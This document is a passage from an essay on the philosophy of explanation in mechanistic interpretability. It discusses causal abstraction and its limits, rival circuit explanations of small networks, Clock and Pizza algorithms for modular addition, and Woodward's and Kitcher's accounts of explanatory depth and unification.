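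The theorem applies only to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, so we can't use it to show that a network that adds numbers is multiplying them. It casts doubt on claims about how the network arrives at its outputs, which are the claims that mechanistic explanations add to a rule about inputs and outputs.

Sutter and colleagues learned the translations from data and compared simple ones with flexible ones, starting with a small network trained to compare two pairs. With linear translations, such as rotations, the interchange accuracy for two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible translations, the accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible translation reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random parameters.

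The next experiments used language models from the Pythia family, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". The hypothesis was that the model first works out the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. Flexible translations achieved 100% interchange accuracy on models with random parameters. They also worked to some extent on the two smallest trained models, neither of which ever learns the task. With linear translations, interchange accuracy for the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end.

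Sutter and colleagues also tested the flexible translations on sentences with names that had not appeared in the data used to fit them, and accuracy was low. So a perfect score on new sentences with familiar names didn't show that the hypothesis was right about the model in general. We should treat the hypothesis and its translation as a single explanation, and this one did not extend to new names. We can't find that limit by measuring interchange accuracy on inputs much like those used to fit the translation.

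Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They think any algorithm that fits in this way is implemented in a minimal sense, because someone could in principle use it to help control the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is deeply explanatory. If a translation has little to do with how the network works, it probably won't help us predict the network's response to new inputs.

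They also say that Sutter and colleagues found the required translations strikingly hard to learn. That is true of one algorithm in the experiments, which copies the first input and then calculates the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of translation, possibly because even the flexible ones weren't flexible enough. But Sutter and colleagues learned nearly perfect translations for other algorithms, so we can't rely on this difficulty to rule out false explanations.

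### Several explanations of one network

Even with much simpler mappings, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to calculate XOR from simpler logical steps, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

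The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could enumerate far more candidate explanations than anyone could in a large model. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that assigned logical steps to its units in a way that matched their activations.

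They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for ways to map them onto parts of the network so that interchange interventions gave perfect results. They found 159 such mappings, with at least one for each algorithm. Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second.

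Two interpretations can fit the same activations, even for a single unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The unit calculates "at least one input is 1" if we treat every activation above 0 as "yes", but "both inputs are 1" if we treat only 2 as "yes". The conflict disappears if we say that the unit counts how many inputs are 1, but Méloux and colleagues considered only interpretations with yes-or-no variables. Some of the ambiguity they found may come from this restriction.

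The 85 circuits are also less contradictory than they seem. Removing the rest of the network shows that a circuit is sufficient for the right answers, but it doesn't show that the network depends on that circuit alone. Two circuits can both be sufficient, just as being white and being wealthy are each sufficient for a loan from the bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. The explanations conflict if each includes the claim that its circuit is the one responsible for the output.

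Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models. When they trained networks to do several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four. A network that uses more of its capacity may have fewer rival explanations. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

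Whether we need a unique explanation depends partly on what we want it for. Someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes may be satisfied with any explanation that reliably predicts the effects of her changes. If two explanations predict different effects for some further intervention, she can perform it and reject at least one. If they predict the same effects for every possible intervention, Woodward's theory gives no reason to think that one shows more of what the output depends on.

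### Stricter tests

One way to reduce the number of explanations is to prefer the simplest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because several of the explanations they found were equally simple. They also ask whether we should reject a completely different algorithm just because it needs one more unit.

Another is to allow only linear translations, which would block the construction behind the theorem. Many researchers already do this, and Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model and shown that it affects the output. But smaller networks do store some variables non-linearly. For example, one network that repeats sequences of symbols records a symbol's position by the size of a pattern and its identity by the pattern's direction. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend linear translations only where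 researchers have a reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, researchers may have to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity, which nobody has found a principled way to do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a closer match between an explanation and the steps inside a model. They distinguish explanations that only reproduce a model's outputs from explanations that are "explanatorily faithful", which they define roughly as follows:

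An explanation is faithful to a model over a given range of inputs to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the model's own.

They argue that each model has only one ideal explanation, stated in terms of the structures the model has learned, and they call it the ur-explanation. In their view, mechanistic interpretability aims for causal, falsifiable explanations of this real structure.

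Their definition excludes a rule that only gives the right totals for the addition network. But "the site stores 9" doesn't specify any activations, so we still need a translation, and the theorem is about which translations to accept. A complete copy of the network would match all its activations without helping anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude such a copy by also requiring explanations to compress what they explain in a way that helps people understand it.

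In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without having to say what it is. They change parts of each network that don't matter for the task, producing variants that should still use the same algorithm. Then they check whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network's variants. If not, they conclude that the networks probably share an algorithm.

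They first tried this on a case with known answers. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They turned each program into 100 networks. On their scale from 0 to 1, different sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43 to each other, but only 0.01 to the counting programs. The method also separated two families of language models that, according to earlier studies, use different circuits to complete sentences like the one about Juana. But it uses linear comparisons, so it could miss a shared algorithm that two networks store in very different ways. It also can't identify the shared algorithm.

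*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel et al., 2026) is the most systematic test of the metrics themselves. It compares over thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten simulated systems with well-established explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and an old computer processor. For each system, it also constructs explanations that are wrong in known ways, which a good score should separate from the right ones.

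Six more experiments contained errors that are hard to detect by observing a system's normal behaviour. Interchange accuracy detected the errors in only two. It checks only the final output, so it can miss an error in an intermediate step. It also never changes the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. For the addition network, it would not test whether activations outside the chosen site can change the total.

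Méloux and colleagues propose a new score, the causal abstraction error, which is the average difference between what an explanation predicts and what the system does under randomly chosen interventions. The interventions can change several variables at once, and some deliberately disturb the supposedly irrelevant parts. The score detected all six errors, but it missed two when those parts were not disturbed. About 30 interventions were enough to detect a bad explanation reliably for most systems, but rare errors require more. If an explanation is wrong in one case out of a hundred, it takes a few hundred random interventions to be fairly sure of finding the error, however large the network is.

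These results are good evidence that disturbing the neglected parts of a system is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that the new score will work on language models, because the same researchers designed the score and the tests and supplied the correct translations. The researchers also say that the score doesn't stop someone from making a translation complicated enough to pass. It therefore needs to be combined with limits on translations, or with tests on new kinds of input like the unfamiliar names.

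### Is more detail more depth?

A mechanistic explanation usually contains more detail than a rule about inputs and outputs. By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, this detail makes the explanation deeper only if it makes the explanation hold under more changes. "The output is the sum of the three digits" is correct for all 1,000 inputs to the addition network. "The network adds the first two digits, stores the result at this site and then adds the third" is correct for the same inputs and also for the million possible swaps at the site. These extra cases are relevant only if we want to know what happens when someone alters the network, not just how the output depends on the digits.

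A more detailed explanation can also have a narrower range. The Dallas trace describes several internal steps, but only for one prompt. The rule that the model names the capital of whichever state the city is in leaves out those steps, but it may hold for thousands of prompts. Neither range contains the other, since the trace covers changes to the model's internal state and the rule covers changes to the question.

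At some point, finer details make no difference to the output. Once we know that the site holds 9, it may not matter how the activations encode it, just as the exact shade of a red tile doesn't matter to the pigeon. A list of every activation would then be longer than the explanation in terms of sums without adding anything about what the output depends on. The encoding could matter again if an engineer stored the activations less precisely to save memory, because some sums might become impossible to distinguish.

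Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, likewise reject the idea that the lowest level is the most real. Biologists explain an animal by its organs, cells or molecules, and each explanation can describe a mechanism. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Some methods for finding features produce a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on their settings. Williams and colleagues suggest judging each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than treating this variation as a failure to find the true features, as researchers often do.

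Several descriptions of the same model can all be useful when they differ in level. A broad "Texas" feature and several narrower ones could all be useful, as long as the broad one is present whenever any of the narrower ones is. But a description can pass a test and still be wrong. If a site in an addition network stores only the sum of the first two digits, a translation that makes it seem to store the sum of the last two is misleading.

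Internal detail is especially useful when a model makes mistakes. Suppose the addition network answers 17 for the input (7, 8, 1), when the correct answer is 16. The rule that the output is the sum of the digits doesn't predict this error. With the mechanistic explanation, we can look for the step that failed. We can copy the site's state into the failed run from a correct run on (9, 6, 1), where the first two digits also add up to 15. If the output changes to 16, the network went wrong before or at the site. If the output is still 17, the error comes later.

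## Scope, or how many models one explanation covers

We could look for the faulty step in the addition network because we knew how that particular network adds. A second network trained on the same sums might add the last two digits first, and our explanation would then be false of it. An explanation true of both networks would have a wider scope, but it may or may not explain either network better.

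### The wrong sort of generality

Hitchcock and Woodward, who measure depth by changes to the system being explained, think generality over other systems is the wrong sort of generality for depth. One of their examples joins Galileo's law of fall to the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The combined law has a wider scope than either law alone, but the part about gases doesn't help explain why an object took three seconds to fall.

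Another example involves two neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, the other in only one species of snail. Generalizations about the first circuit apply to far more animals, but they may hold under exactly the same changes to the circuit as generalizations about the second. Hitchcock and Woodward see no reason to call them deeper. On their account, even a generalization that covers the whole universe can fail to be explanatory. The radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero everywhere, but it isn't clear what intervention could test this generalization.

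Similarly, if a bank in another country happens to use the same formula and threshold as the loan model, one rule covers both banks, but the applicant learns nothing more about why the first bank refused her.

### Buijsman's argument

Buijsman nevertheless counts an explanation as better if it also covers other models. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. An explanation is better if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.
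2. One such question is how a model's output would have changed if its training data had been different.
3. Different training data usually produce a different function from inputs to outputs, which is strictly speaking a different model.
4. To answer the question, a generalization must therefore cover more than one model, so the model has to be one of its variables, alongside the inputs.

He concludes that a generalization that applies to more models gives a better explanation than one that applies to a single model.

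The premises fit the loan model well. The rule that includes the default rate covers both the original model and the retrained one. Hitchcock and Woodward would also call it deeper, because it turns a background condition into a variable. They don't think covering the retrained model makes the rule deeper, just as they don't think applying to Mars makes Newton's laws deeper than Galileo's.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. They give a reason to cover the models that this one would have become if its training had been different in some way, but not the foreign bank's model, which nobody would get by changing the data or anything else the rule mentions. Scope is therefore a case of depth only when the explanation cites a variable whose value differs between the models and shows how the output depends on it. Otherwise scope is a separate virtue, which can still be useful, for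 instance to an auditor who has to examine both banks and wants to do the work once.

Even the first kind of scope matters only for some questions. Our applicant can't retrain the model, so knowing about the default rate won't help her get a loan from it.

### The fish and the fingers

Buijsman's example is a network that recognizes the tench, a freshwater fish, by human fingers. Anglers like to be photographed holding tench, so the training pictures almost always show the fish in someone's hands. He suggests that the network came to rely on fingers because they correlated strongly with the label, which made them the easiest way for training to improve accuracy, even though they are irrelevant to what a tench is.

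Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 training pictures show a tench, and that fingers appear in 90 of these and in 10 of the other 900. A network that answers "tench" whenever it detects fingers is right on 90 + 890 = 980 pictures, or 98%. Now suppose the developers collect new pictures, so that fingers appear in 50 of the 100 tench pictures and in 200 of the other 900. The same strategy is right on only 50 + 700 = 750 pictures, fewer than the 900 it would get right by never answering "tench". A network trained on the new pictures would have to rely on something else, such as the shape of the fish.

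The explanation therefore supports an intervention on the data, and Buijsman points out that it also suggests the remedy of adding pictures of tench without fingers. It explains why the network would call other fish "tench" if someone held them. It also covers very different models, such as a system that rejects women who apply for engineering jobs because most of the engineers in its training data were men.

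But the two cases may need different remedies. The labels in the fish pictures are correct, and the only problem is that fingers correlate with them. If the labels in the hiring data are past decisions by recruiters who preferred men, the labels are themselves biased, and collecting more of the same decisions won't help. The shared explanation doesn't include this difference, or specify how strong a correlation has to be, or which feature a network will use when several correlate with the label, as fingers, fishing jackets and riverbanks might. Buijsman calls the explanation highly simplistic and says that a deeper one would show exactly how the correlation affects the output.

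Thomas Blanchard, whose definitions of abstraction and specificity we used earlier, wrote about a similar contrast with the psychologists Nadya Vasilyeva and Tania Lombrozo in *Stability, breadth and guidance* (2018). Philosophers often praise generalizations for being stable, meaning that they hold in many different circumstances. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo argue that this term covers two separate virtues, breadth and guidance. Breadth is the range of cases to which a generalization applies. "Mary has a gene that makes people take risks" is broader than "Mary has a gene that makes people go bungee-jumping". Guidance is how well a generalization picks out the cases in which the effect occurs. If only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease, "high levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" gives better guidance than the same claim about cholesterol in general, which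 is wrong about people who have high levels of the other kind.

The explanation of the tench network applies to many models but gives little guidance about which ones. We could improve the guidance by adding that a network relies on an irrelevant feature when that feature is easier to detect than the relevant ones and predicts the label nearly as well. To apply this condition, we would still need a way to measure how easy a feature is to detect.

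### Averaging over models

Buijsman proposes to measure the accuracy of a generalization G by its average squared error over a set of models B and a set of inputs X. Written out, this is:

error of G = average of (G's prediction for model b and input x − b's output for x)², over every b in B and x in X

If we write an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, the error is the share of wrong predictions. The rule with a threshold of 20 is always right about the loan model and wrong 12% of the time about the retrained version, whose threshold is 25, so its error across the two models is (0 + 0.12) ÷ 2 = 0.06. The rule that requires an income of 36 has an error of 0.27, and the rule that includes the default rate has an error of 0.

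The result depends on which models we put in B. Suppose B contains the original model and nine models from other banks that each learned a threshold of 25. The rule with a threshold of 20 now has an error of 0.108, while a rule with a threshold of 25 has an error of only 0.012. Yet the second rule is wrong about 96 inputs to the model we wanted to explain. We should therefore require that an explanation be accurate about the original model before we average over the others.

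Buijsman accepts that covering more models isn't always better and that the models should be relevant to the one being explained. He mentions versions of the same model with different training data, or models of the same type, but leaves the definition of relevance to future work. The distinction between the two banks suggests a partial answer. For depth, the relevant models are those we would get by changing something the explanation cites. For scope as a separate virtue, relevance depends on which models someone has to deal with.

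### Addition on a clock face

Small networks that do modular addition are a good test of scope, because researchers have proposed explanations for them that cover more and more networks. Modular addition works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The networks learn the same operation with a prime number of hours, such as 59 or 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network soon memorized those pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all of the others correctly too.

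They found that the network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. It combines the positions of the two inputs, a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score:

score of c = cos (w × (a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between one number and the next, which is 30 degrees on an ordinary clock. For 10 + 3, the right answer, 1, scores cos 0° = 1, which is only slightly more than the 0.87 that 2 scores. The network widens this gap by adding scores from several circles that arrange the numbers differently. On a second clock, each number might be 150 degrees from the next, so 1 still scores 1 but 2 scores −0.87. With both clocks, the right answer totals 2 and no wrong answer totals more than 1.

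The actual network used five circles, and this formula accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with formulas that each used a single circle, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five circles from the output made the network much worse, while removing other patterns did no harm. The results were broadly similar with other primes, more layers and different amounts of training data, so the explanation seemed to have a fairly wide scope.

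### From clocks to pizzas

Changing one part of the network was enough to challenge that impression. In a normal transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much information to take from each input. Because this amount can vary with the inputs, the network can multiply quantities, which the algorithm on the circle requires. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a normal transformer with one whose attention was constant, both trained on addition modulo 59. They concluded that the normal transformer used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, which they call the Clock, and that the one with constant attention used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

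The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 and the midpoint of 12 and 4 lie on the same line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum from the line. This fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formula for the scores therefore has an extra factor:

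score of c = |cos (w × (a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos (w × (a + b − c))

The factor is 1 when the inputs are the same and 0 when they are opposite each other on a circle. The network compensates by using several circles, since inputs that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on the others.

When Zhong and colleagues looked at single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle left, the network answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, and it failed completely when the inputs were certain distances apart. The normal transformer's accuracy didn't depend on that distance.

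They also varied the amount of attention gradually. Networks with little attention learned the Pizza and networks with a lot learned the Clock, with a sharp transition in between. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher level of attention. This is the kind of rule across models that Buijsman wants. It adds depth as well as scope, because it treats attention and width as variables, so we can work out which algorithm a network would have learned if they had been different.

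The rule still left out many networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, as did about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added.

### One algorithm for all of them?

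In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after an old result about remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows down the possibilities, and only the number 10 satisfies both.

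This exact method needs a modulus that factors into smaller numbers, as 91 = 7 × 13 does. A prime modulus doesn't, but a network can do something similar with numbers that are close together on a circle. Suppose the modulus is 11 and the right answer is 4. One group of units might respond to 3, 4 and 5, which are neighbours on a circle with the numbers in their usual order. Another group might respond to 1, 4 and 7, which are neighbours on a circle that goes up in threes. Only 4 gets a response from both groups. Real units respond more strongly to some of these numbers than to others, so the network adds up their responses and outputs the answer with the highest total.

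McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers and on simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers and both prime and composite moduli. In most cases, they could replace the units' activity with the wave patterns the theory predicts and keep the networks accurate. They also proved, under some assumptions, that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained followed this pattern, except for those that had a single hidden layer and couldn't learn their own way of representing the numbers. In those networks, the number of circles is about half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues know which changes remove this exception but not why.

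There is good reason to be careful with the word "universal" here. According to McCracken and colleagues, other researchers proposed in 2023 that networks use one algorithm for a whole family of mathematical operations, including modular addition and the reordering of lists. A later study found a different algorithm in networks trained under the same conditions to reorder lists. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their own algorithm extends to the whole family, but they had not tested the operations between the two extremes of modular addition and list reordering.

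### What the wider explanation leaves out

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general procedure that programmers can implement in different ways. The algorithm specifies that the network narrows down the answer on several circles and combines the results, but not how the network calculates a position on a circle. The table applies this to two questions about a network.

| Explanation | What happens to distant inputs if only one circle is left? | How many circles would a network need for a much larger modulus? |
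|---|---|---|
| Clock | No worse than for nearby inputs | No prediction |
| Pizza | The network fails at some distances | No prediction |
| Shared algorithm | No prediction | Slightly more |

The shared algorithm includes the modulus as a variable, which makes it deeper than the other two in one respect, but it leaves out the effect of the distance between the inputs. This omission hardly matters while the network is intact, since networks of both kinds answer every sum correctly. In Woodward's terms, the difference between Clock and Pizza is then irrelevant to the answer, given that the network combines enough circles. The difference becomes relevant when someone removes circles, so an engineer who wants to shrink the network would need the more specific explanation.

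Some of the same researchers have since argued that the two types of model differ less than was thought. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one model of each type, both released by Zhong and colleagues. In each model, they looked at the total input to units that use the same circle, before those units respond. More than 99% of the variation in this input lay in two dimensions and formed a disc, as expected if the model adds two positions, as the Pizza does. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

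If they are right, Nanda and colleagues' formula can still describe the scores well, but the account of how a normal transformer arrives at them needs revising. The shared disc is strong evidence against two completely separate algorithms, but later parts of a network can use the same disc in different ways, and Zhong and colleagues did measure large differences between the outputs of their two models. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that in one design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the variation fills four dimensions and forms the surface of a doughnut instead of a disc. A single explanation of all these networks still has to leave out something about how each one works.

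### From one language model to another

Researchers usually examine one or a few language models and hope to learn about others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be, which is a statistical version of Buijsman's unsolved problem. It is also unclear what it means for two models to have "the same" mechanism. Trott suggests that the parts could do the same job, develop at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, connect to other parts in similar ways, or have similar patterns of weights. A claim about one model can hold for another in some of these respects but not in others.

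Trott tested two of them on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that take information from other words. Some heads attend mainly to the word or word fragment just before the current one. He looked for these heads in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine versions of each size that started from different random values. In nearly all the models, they appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, and one curve for all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous word. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between sizes.

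This is encouraging for claims about when a mechanism develops, but the test was easy. The models came from one family and learned from the same data, the largest had only 410 million parameters, and attending to the previous word is useful to almost any language model. Trott also notes that he measured where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what they contribute to the output.

More complicated mechanisms are harder to compare, because methods that divide a model's activity into features do so separately for each model. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that features from two models therefore have no built-in correspondence, so "feature 17" in one is unrelated to "feature 17" in the other. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a way to learn a correspondence, which uses a circuit in one model to predict which parts matter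 in another without a full search of the second model. The paper cites earlier evidence that models of different sizes use similar algorithms, although different components carry them out. But a flexible enough correspondence could make unrelated circuits seem to match, just as a flexible translation could make the wrong algorithm fit the addition network. The method limits this risk by penalizing correspondences that link many parts. Testing the predicted circuit by intervening on the second model would give better evidence that the explanation applies there.

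An explanation may also fail to carry over within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits found on one version of a task and tested them on another version in the same model. One task was completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. In all three models, the circuit for names did not work well enough when letters replaced the names, and the circuit for letters failed on names. Across the seven pairs of versions that failed in both directions, the two circuits shared 30% to 48% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same data and under 3% for random circuits. For arithmetic and for continuing sequences, no pair failed in both directions.

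To find out whether other models also use Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, researchers should first check that the explanation holds for other prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They can then look for features that play the same role in a second model, probably in different places, and repeat the swap there. If the swap has the same effect, the explanation has a wider scope. A deeper explanation would also identify what about the models or their training determines whether they use this step.

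## Unification, or deriving much from few principles

An explanation could cover a hundred language models by describing them one after another. It would have a wide scope, but the description of one model wouldn't help us understand the next. On Philip Kitcher's account, the quality of an explanation depends on both how much we can derive and how few patterns of argument we need to derive it.

### Argument patterns

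Kitcher starts with schematic sentences, in which letters replace some of the words. *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (Prasetya, 2022) gives Kitcher's example "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". Filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, such as the name of a gene variant for A. A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences, and a classification specifies which are premises and which follow from the others. An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, its filling instructions and its classification.

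For refusals by the loan model, the schematic argument could be:

1. Applicant a has an income of i.
2. Applicant a has a debt of d.
3. The model refuses anyone for whom i − 2 × d is below 20, and i − 2 × d is below 20.
4. Therefore, the model refuses a.

The filling instructions are to replace a with an applicant, and i and d with that person's income and debt in thousands. The first three lines are premises and the fourth follows from them. This pattern yields our applicant's refusal and the other 379 refusals among the 800 inputs. A similar pattern yields the 420 approvals.

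A set of patterns unifies more if it yields a wider range of conclusions, needs fewer kinds of premises, and has more stringent patterns, meaning they put tighter limits on what may replace the letters. Newton's mechanics does well on all three counts. It yields the motions of planets, projectiles and tides from a handful of laws, and only masses, positions and velocities may replace the letters. A pattern can also cover many cases without being stringent. We could argue that the bank's computer decided to refuse someone, that the bank does whatever its computer decides, and that the bank therefore refused her. The same pattern covers every bank with a computer, but we could put any decision into it. Kitcher has no exact measure of stringency, and he concedes that there may be no definite way to weigh the three criteria against each other.

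His account gives a clear reason to prefer the loan rule to a list of all 800 decisions, which Woodward's theory does not easily give. We can also derive each refusal from the list, but the third line then needs a different entry for each kind of applicant, so we would have to accept 800 separate facts instead of one.

### Less unified explanations

Kitcher also uses unification to exclude bad explanations. In his view, birth control pills don't explain why a man isn't pregnant, because our explanations are more unified if we always cite his sex. He also holds that the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height, because such explanations don't belong to the set that best organizes our beliefs.

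Hitchcock and Woodward point out that this works only if an explanation that unifies less than its best rival explains nothing. But then Galileo's law explains nothing about falling objects, because Newton's laws unify more, and Newton's laws explain nothing either, because Einstein's unify more than Newton's. If Kitcher instead allows that explanations that unify less still explain a little, then the pills explain a little too.

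He could reply that Galileo's law still explains things because it follows, at least approximately, from a more unified theory. But "no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant" also follows from something more unified, the fact that no man becomes pregnant, so by the same reasoning it would explain things too.

Hitchcock and Woodward avoid the problem because they have a minimum requirement as well as degrees of depth. The claim about the pills fails the requirement because it isn't right about any testing intervention. Galileo's law meets it but is less deep than Newton's. The problem is a strong objection to using unification as a complete theory of explanation, but unification could still improve an explanation that has passed a test like Woodward's.

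### The network that grades breast tissue

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon doesn't make the phenomenon any less explainable. They call this the "indefeasibility thesis", and use it to reject the belief, held by many people in machine learning, that more accurate models are less explainable because they tend to be more complicated.

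Their example is a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms, since dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. It uses ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design, and its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. In testing, it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time when choosing among four grades and 87% of the time when choosing between dense and non-dense. When a hospital used it, agreement rose to 90% and 94%.

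Erasmus and colleagues apply four accounts of explanation to this network:

- On Hempel's main account, we explain a grade by deriving it from the network's weights, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable grade.
- On his account of statistical explanation, we explain the network's accuracy by showing that its training procedure and data made accuracy likely.
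- On Wesley Salmon's causal account, we trace how signals travel through the network and interact.
- On more recent accounts of mechanisms, we describe the network's parts and what they do, from the input to the output.

They argue that complexity doesn't make an explanation worse on any of these accounts. If a conclusion follows from a law, it also follows from a longer list of laws that together imply the first one. The longer derivation may be much harder to understand, but it is still a derivation, just as a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

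This is convincing as a claim about what counts as an explanation. Hempel's main account supports it least, because that account requires a law, and the weights of one hospital's network are hardly a law of nature. But Woodward's theory doesn't require laws, and it also accepts very long explanations, such as Bob's formula for the entire image network.

The thesis doesn't imply that a complicated explanation is a good one. Erasmus and colleagues say that added complexity can make an explanation worse by reducing understanding. They even think that Hempel's kind of explanation is still an explanation after irrelevant details are added. For example, an explanation of why salt dissolved gets worse if someone adds that a magician had put a hex on the salt, but it still explains why the salt dissolved. A ranking of explanations needs to account for this difference in quality.

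### Counting the weights

Prasetya accepts the argument for these four accounts but thinks it fails for Kitcher's, which Erasmus and colleagues had left out. He finds that the breast-density network does well only on stringency. It is stringent because the letters in its first layer may be replaced only by numbers for the image's pixels. Its range is narrow, since it only grades breast tissue. It also needs a vast number of premises, because he counts the weights as premises and a network with 18 layers has a great many. He rejects joining them into one long premise and concludes that the network is not explainable on Kitcher's account.

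The weights still unify the network's grades despite their number, because one fixed set yields the grade of any mammogram. A list of the grades would need a new entry for every new image. The weights are much less economical than the loan rule but much more economical than a list.

We could also count the premises differently. Most of the derivation repeats the same steps, in which the network multiplies numbers by weights, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero. If we treat these steps as the pattern, the weights are values that we fill in, just as we fill in the masses and positions of the planets in Newton's laws. The pattern then covers every network of this design, but it is less stringent. With suitable weights, such a network can give almost any grades to a set of images, whereas Newton's laws rule out many orbits whatever the masses of the planets.

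Prasetya allows an exception if a smaller set of principles yields all the weights. The training procedure is short, and it determines the weights when combined with the data and the random choices made during training. But the data include 41,479 images with many thousands of pixels each, so this would replace a large set of premises with an even larger one.

### The network or a theory about it

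A more serious problem with Prasetya's argument about range is that it treats the network as a theory. He objects that the network only grades breast tissue, as if the question were how much of the world it accounts for, but Erasmus and colleagues had asked whether we can explain the network's outputs. We can explain the orbit of Mars, even though Mars doesn't supply any patterns of argument, because Newton's laws apply to it and to many other things. To explain the network's outputs, we likewise need general principles that apply to the network.

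The relevant range is how many facts about the breast-density network, and perhaps about others, we can derive from a theory of networks. If range worked as Prasetya suggests, a chatbot that can discuss breast tissue, tides and tax law would be easier to explain than a network with one narrow task, which seems backwards. Prasetya may be right that the breast-density network doesn't unify medicine, but something could still unify the network's behaviour.

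In their reply, *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) argue that unification is a feature of whole theories, so we can't use it to decide whether a single derivation is an explanation. They also argue that a derivation from a less unified set of patterns is still an explanation, though it may advance our understanding less.

The second claim faces Hitchcock and Woodward's dilemma. If derivations from less unified sets still explain, Kitcher can no longer exclude the pill and shadow derivations. Erasmus and Brunet point out that Kitcher's explanations are all deductive arguments of Hempel's kind, but the derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow is also a deductive argument. Erasmus and Brunet therefore need another way to exclude it, such as Woodward's requirement that the outcome change under an intervention.

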